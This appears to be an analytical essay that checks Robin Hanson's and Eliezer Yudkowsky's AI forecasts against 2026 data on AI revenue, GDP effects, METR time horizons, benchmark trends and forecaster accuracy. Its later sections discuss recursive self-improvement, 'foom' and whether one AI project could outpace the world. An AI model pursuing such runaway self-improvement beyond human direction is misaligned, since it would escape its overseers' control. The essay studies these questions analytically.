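Hanson was right when he described AI's share around 2022 as very low and rising very slowly. The share is still very low, but it is no longer rising slowly, because the two companies' combined revenue has grown more than fivefold in a year. If that revenue kept multiplying by five each year, it would equal 10% of today's world labour income in about two and a half years. If it doubled each year, it would take five and a half years, and if it rose by the same $88 billion each year, it would take 67 years. One year of data isn't enough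 to tell which path AI is on. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's run rate had not risen for two months and that its quarterly performance was almost 20% below its own projections.

Companies are spending as if growth will continue. Wachter and Wachter argue that the big technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits rise in line with their investment, and use this to infer what the companies' managers must expect. In the resulting scenarios, AI makes up between 8% and 39% of the American economy by 2030. That sector includes more than the sale of work done by AI, and the managers may be wrong, but they are staking far more than anyone in the wagers above.

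Falling prices also hide much of the increase in the work AI does. Economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada estimate that the American AI sector was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and that its quality-adjusted output was growing by 2,600% a year, according to the newsletter Import AI. Revenue grows far more slowly because the price of a given level of ability falls almost as fast as output rises. If output rises 27-fold and the price falls to a thirteenth, revenue only about doubles. The adjustment probably exaggerates AI's economic importance, because an answer does not become thirteen times as useful when the cost of producing it falls to a thirteenth.

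### Effects on output and jobs so far

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to compare the actual economy with one without the boom. The accompanying rise in share prices also made people richer and more willing to spend. Including that effect, he estimated that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

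The building effect is small mainly because Americans import most of the equipment. When a company buys $100 of foreign chips, investment and imports both rise by $100. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so GDP doesn't change. Hanson's hardware statistic also left out these imports. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) similarly found in the accounts for the first three quarters of 2025 that AI investment boosted demand far more than it boosted GDP growth.

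A year earlier, Furman had produced a figure that seemed to show the opposite. Lichtenberg (2025), *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported his calculation that the economy grew at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025, excluding investment in data centres and information technology. Furman had subtracted that investment without estimating what would have happened if there had been no boom. In the 2026 simulation, strong demand from AI leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which discourages other investment such as housing. Without AI, some of that other spending would have taken its place. Furman's model implies that if the building boom and the gains in share prices disappeared, the loss would be roughly the same size but would arrive faster.

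Neither calculation measures whether AI makes workers more productive or replaces them, which is what most forecasters care about. Furman thought he saw small gains in productivity but called them debatable. Economists at the Federal Reserve were more doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that a recent rise in productivity probably had causes that predated generative AI, and that the effects on jobs were small and mixed. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the jump in revenue that summer. They also found that most companies used AI lightly or not at all, so the small effects on output and jobs are better evidence of slow adoption than of limits in what AI can do.

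## How the predictions about AI's abilities and takeoff came out

Hanson asked AI researchers how far their own fields had moved towards human level in the previous twenty years, then extended their answers in a straight line. Sales and job figures are a poor test of those answers, because AI can be very capable even when adoption is slow. More than ten years have passed since most of the researchers replied, which is long enough to check the projections against results in language, analogy, tutoring, robotic grasping and video description, which had impressed Hanson at the conference where he began asking.

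### Five kinds of work

Claire Cardie said in 2013 that natural language processing had covered 20% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. At that rate, one percentage point a year, it would reach 33% in 2026. Henry Kautz's 2016 estimate of 10% in twenty years gives 15% by the same method. Nobody had a scale for measuring this distance, so nobody can tell whether the true figure is 33% or 40%. But a field can progress so far beyond its projection that the choice of scale hardly matters.

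Peter Norvig thought in 2014 that computers still had far to go in answering deeper questions. Forecasting world events is a hard version of that task because a system has to decide what to look up, read the news and weigh it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems have probably matched the best human forecasters on a test of this. One of them splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

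Language models remain weaker at some other kinds of judgement. They did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Despite these gaps, a field that has matched superforecasters is more than a third of the way to human level in any ordinary sense. Cardie and Kautz may have described the previous twenty years fairly, but their figures were far too low as forecasts.

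The video program that Hanson admired in 2012 wrote sentences that judges considered true only 26.7% of the time. He called this "actually pretty impressive, once you understand just how hard the problem is". If that rate had risen from zero over the previous twenty years and continued to rise at the same pace, it would reach 45% in 2026. *Video-MME* (Fu et al., 2024) tested AI models on 2,700 multiple-choice questions about 900 videos, some of them an hour long. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 75% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because choosing an answer is easier than writing a sentence. But the 2012 program worked on simple clips and could not have attempted a question about an hour of film.

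Melanie Mitchell's estimate of 5% for analogical reasoning implies 8.5% by 2026. A reader who returned to Hanson's post after ten years thought that recent work on language was an advance of less than 15%. Webb, Holyoak and Lu then gave GPT-3 puzzles that require finding the rule behind a pattern and completing it, in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023). GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of them. Mitchell and Martha Lewis altered some of the puzzles, for example by shuffling the alphabet, in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024). People still did well, but the GPT models did much worse, which suggests that they had partly relied on having seen similar puzzles. Mitchell's 5% looks too low, though by how much depends on whether later models have overcome this weakness.

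Wendy Hall said that computer-assisted training had come less than 1% of the way, which implies less than 2% by 2026. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with classroom teaching for 194 Harvard physics students, who learned more than twice as much from the tutor in less time. The lecturers had given the tutor worked solutions and careful instructions, and the trial covered only two lessons, so it doesn't show that a machine could teach a whole course. Even so, an estimate below 2% looks far too low.

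Aaron Dollar gave a similar figure for robotic grasping, and his has held up best. *Learning ambidextrous robot grasping policies* (Mahler et al., 2019) describes a robot with a gripper and a suction cup that picked unfamiliar objects out of a bin, succeeding on more than 95% of attempts at over 300 picks an hour. But people also use their hands for tasks like folding a shirt or threading a needle, where they feel the material move and constantly adjust. If Dollar meant that kind of skill, a low figure may still be about right. He had also said that progress was speeding up, which a straight-line extrapolation from his figure ignores.

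| Field | Estimate for the previous 20 years | Straight line to 2026 | A measured result | How the estimate looks now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 10–20% | 15–33% | Probably level with superforecasters at forecasting | Far too low |
| Describing video | 5–10%, Hanson's guess for his own area | 8.5–17% | About 75% on questions about videos (2024) | Too low |
| Analogy | 5% | 8.5% | Matched or beat students on most puzzles (2023), but not on altered ones (2024) | Probably too low |
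| Tutoring | Under 1% | Under 2% | Twice the learning of a class, over two lessons (2025) | Far too low |
| Grasping | Under 1% | Under 2% | Over 95% success at picking from bins (2019) | Too low for picking, perhaps right for finer skills |

The dated results come from models and robots that are now old, so current systems probably do better.

Hanson treated the fields as separate samples of how fast AI advances. But progress in language, video, analogy and tutoring has come largely from the same source, general models that learn from huge amounts of data. A specialist looking back over twenty years of work on tutoring software could not have predicted this, because it did not come from tutoring research. Taking the median of many fields protects a forecast against one unusual field, but not against a method that speeds up most of them at once. Grasping is the exception among the five, and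 robots have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from.

### Whether progress has been steady

Hanson's first respondents saw no noticeable acceleration. Researchers now have three widely used measures of the pace of AI, and all three show acceleration, though at different times.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. According to 80,000 Hours, the horizon doubled about every seven months until the middle of 2024, which made it about three times as long each year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each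 year.

On a logarithmic chart, time horizons lie close to a straight line, and most new models are only somewhat better than the ones before. That fits Hanson's belief in small steps. But he expected small steps to mean a long wait, and the trend has been fast. Going from 27 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours would take just over six doublings, or less than two years at the present pace.

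The same point may explain some of the low answers in Hanson's survey. Todd admits that he had not fully appreciated how a steady trend looks on a benchmark, where a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A field at 5% needs a little over four doublings to reach 100%. If each doubling takes five years, that is about 22 years, compared with 380 on Hanson's straight line.

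The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time never changes by as much as 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have hired more capable people to time the harder tasks, which could still bias the doubling time.

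The tasks are also unlike most work. 80,000 Hours notes that they are well-specified problems in software, security and machine learning, where a computer can check the answer, so companies can train models intensively on such problems. The people timed for the human baseline were new to the code. Someone who worked with it every day might need only a tenth as long, which would make the models look less impressive. By METR's rule of thumb, a model at its 50% horizon always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest, so a second attempt at a failed task may well fail too.

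The most serious challenge comes from data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in those data with the length extrapolated from METR's results. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

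Part of this gap may come from the tasks people choose. If a quarter of employees' requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, even a perfect system can't succeed 80% of the time. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies with usable data. But it is hard to explain all of a more than hundredfold gap in these ways, and the gap fits METR's finding that models are weaker at work that needs judgement.

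The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks from many areas into one score. According to 80,000 Hours, it rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024 and has risen two to three times as fast since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In its own study, Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures but warns that they mostly concern programming and mathematics. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

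Pretraining loss, which measures the error in a model's predictions before its later training, followed almost the opposite course. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on that stage.

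Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration in loss from early 2026, but the capability indexes show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports, as an explanation for this gap, METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use a longer output. The jump in loss could also be partly measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this but reports that Toby Ord is worried about it, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small.

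| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Main thing it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | Doubled every 7 months until mid-2024 | Doubles about every 3.6 months | Work that nobody can easily score |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly constant from 2022 to 2024 | Two to three times faster since September 2024 | Abilities that no benchmark tests |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fell 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 | Falls 0.156 a year since February 2026 | Gains from reinforcement learning |

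Reinforcement learning probably drove most of the progress in 2024 and 2025, and pretraining probably began to improve quickly again in 2026. Hanson's forecast of centuries depended on a roughly constant pace of progress, and none of the three measures shows one, though he could fairly say that no single measure captures progress towards human-level AI.

### The 2008 debate against events

No project has suddenly left all the others behind, so Hanson has so far been right about the central question of the debate. nostalgebraist describes how OpenAI sped up in 2024 and moved ahead on the Epoch index, then Anthropic sped up about a year later and overtook it. As Hanson expected, the companies also sell their models to almost anyone who will pay, instead of keeping them to themselves like UberTool, the company he imagined. They do keep some models back, however, and OpenAI's chart includes an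 internal one well ahead of GPT-6.2, the strongest model OpenAI had released.

Hanson argued that leaks, shared standards and common suppliers keep competitors close together. The companies do behave as if leaks matter. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. This counts against Yudkowsky's 2008 view that projects with different designs would struggle to use one another's advances, because companies would have little reason to hide advances that rivals couldn't use. But effective secrecy would let a lead grow, so Hanson's argument becomes weaker as companies publish less.

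Yudkowsky was right about how AI would acquire its abilities. Hanson had found it plausible that people would have to supply most of a mind's knowledge by hand, as in Cyc. Instead, a general learning method now gathers that knowledge from data, and Pachocki describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the result. Hanson can still point out that content mattered, because the models need an enormous amount of human writing, although entering it did not take centuries.

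Yudkowsky also put more weight than Hanson did on AI that improves AI. When they discussed what lets one competitor pull ahead, Yudkowsky proposed adding "recursivity" to Hanson's list, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea. By 2026, AI developers routinely used AI in their own work. 80,000 Hours cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code.

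METR estimated that Anthropic's AI had been advancing at about twice its earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process behind foom. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause. Nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation, that Anthropic got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI had a year earlier, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. The cause matters because a one-time gain from reinforcement learning will run out, while a gain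 from AI research assistants grows as they improve.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divided the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He concluded that the first link was much stronger than he had thought. The second could still fail, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A doubling of speed without a matching increase in computing power rules out the strictest claims about such bottlenecks, which he had seen economists endorse, but computing power could still become a bottleneck later. He came to expect the automation of AI research much sooner, but raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately.

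These events fit neither man's 2008 picture well. Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI would "either flatline or FOOM", with only a narrow range of outcomes in between. AI has now contributed to its own development for more than a year, and METR estimates that this has roughly doubled the speed of progress, which falls within that narrow range. He could answer that people still direct the research and that AI does not yet improve itself without them. That may be correct, but he had given no way to tell in advance how much of the research an AI must do before his prediction applies.

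Yudkowsky also wrongly expected the decisive advance to come from programmers with a deep insight into intelligence, who could then run ahead of everyone else. Companies built today's systems mostly by greatly increasing their spending on a process that Pachocki calls "less interpretable" than designing something from scratch. Yudkowsky underestimated how fast machine learning would improve, too. In his 2017 remarks on AlphaGo Zero, he admitted that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains. He explained that reality "held a more extreme position than I did" on the spectrum between himself and Hanson.

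Yudkowsky counted even his own miss as evidence against Hanson. That is reasonable on the question of how quickly a simple learning method can master a task, but not on whether one project could outpace the rest of the world, since other teams soon built strong Go programs too. Hanson told Nielsen in 2026 that he remained sceptical of a sudden takeover by a single system, and events so far give him no reason to change his mind about that. He has hardly changed his view of when human-level AI will arrive, although he has good reason to.

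When OpenAI published its loss figures, Yudkowsky commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This counts against forecasters on every side. A company can use a smooth loss curve to estimate roughly how good its next model will be at predicting text, but not whether the model will be able to prove theorems or break into computers. Small steps in the technology can therefore bring sudden changes in what people can do with it, as Yudkowsky had warned.

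### How other forecasters did

Hanson was far from alone in expecting too little, and the individual forecasts in Todd's October 2026 comparison show by how much.

| Who made the forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054 | OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof, in September 2026 |
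| Most forecasters | METR's time horizon at 80% success reaches 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | Superhuman AI within a few years | Events have moved at 70 to 90% of its pace |

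The mathematics forecast is the most striking miss. The median date in that survey of more than a thousand people who had published at leading AI conferences was about 28 years too late. Todd did little better, giving AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, as did many experienced researchers.

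This matters for Hanson's method, which relies on the judgement of people with experience in a field. They knew how hard the problems were for the tools they had used, but that experience was much less useful for judging a new tool. Company leaders, whom outsiders often accused of hype, made more accurate predictions. Todd's rule is that whatever they expected in six months took six to eighteen.

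Forecasters who knew the field well could still underestimate its progress over a few weeks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model had helped to bring forecasts forward, gave 24 hours as her median for METR's time horizon at the end of the year, when the best model was at about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that a new model had reached about 12 hours within two months and that her forecast already felt much too conservative. By November the best measured figure had risen to 27 hours, close to her original median and well inside her range of 15 to 40. METR had changed its tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests she may have overcorrected in March after a single measurement with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

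Todd's verdict also depends on which predictions he chose. Epoch AI reviewed an earlier set of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly accurate. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best system scored 40.7%. They were 12 to 13 points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on one of computer security. All the clear errors were underestimates, but they were far smaller than the ones in Todd's table. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

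A simple method would often have done better than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in a large 2022 tournament failed to beat either an algorithm that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends, which favoured both algorithms. The result supports Hanson's preference for extrapolation but not his choice of trend, which ended, for most of his respondents, between 2012 and 2017. Todd's early forecasts were too slow partly because he averaged the fast trend after 2024 with the slower one before it.

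### What nobody can score yet

Hanson was confident that human-level AI would take more than thirty years, which meant not before the early 2050s, and his median estimate was 2150. Neither prediction has failed so far, because no AI can yet do nearly all the mental work people do at similar quality and cost. The tests of judgement and the figures from inside OpenAI and Google are the best evidence that AI is still far from that level.

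They are poor evidence that human-level AI is more than a century away. Suppose Naam is right that AI can reliably handle only about 12 minutes of real work, and suppose that human-level AI must handle a working year just as reliably. A working year is 10,000 times as long, which is a little over 13 doublings.

| Each doubling takes | Time from 12 minutes to a working year |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 4 years |
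| 7 months | 8 years |
| 2 years | 27 years |
| 9.3 years | 124 years, or until 2150 |

The calculation is crude, because some abilities may not lie on this scale at all, and a system could complete year-long software projects and still be a bad manager. But it shows that even from a pessimistic starting point, progress would have to slow almost to a halt for 2150 to be right. The population decline that Hanson now worries about would slow it that much only if AI is still well short of human level when the decline begins.

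His other large predictions also can't be tested until human-level AI exists. Nobody can say yet whether the economy would then double every few months. His claim that ems will come first looks much less likely than it did in 2016, but it will be proven wrong only if another kind of AI reaches human level before they do.

Foom is also untested. The rival companies have stayed close together while people did much of the research and each company could hire from the others. Yudkowsky's prediction is about what happens when an AI does nearly all of the research. Even a small lead could then grow quickly, or a shortage of computing power could hold every company to a similar pace. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If he is anywhere near right, this part of the 2008 debate will be tested more than a century before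 Hanson's date.
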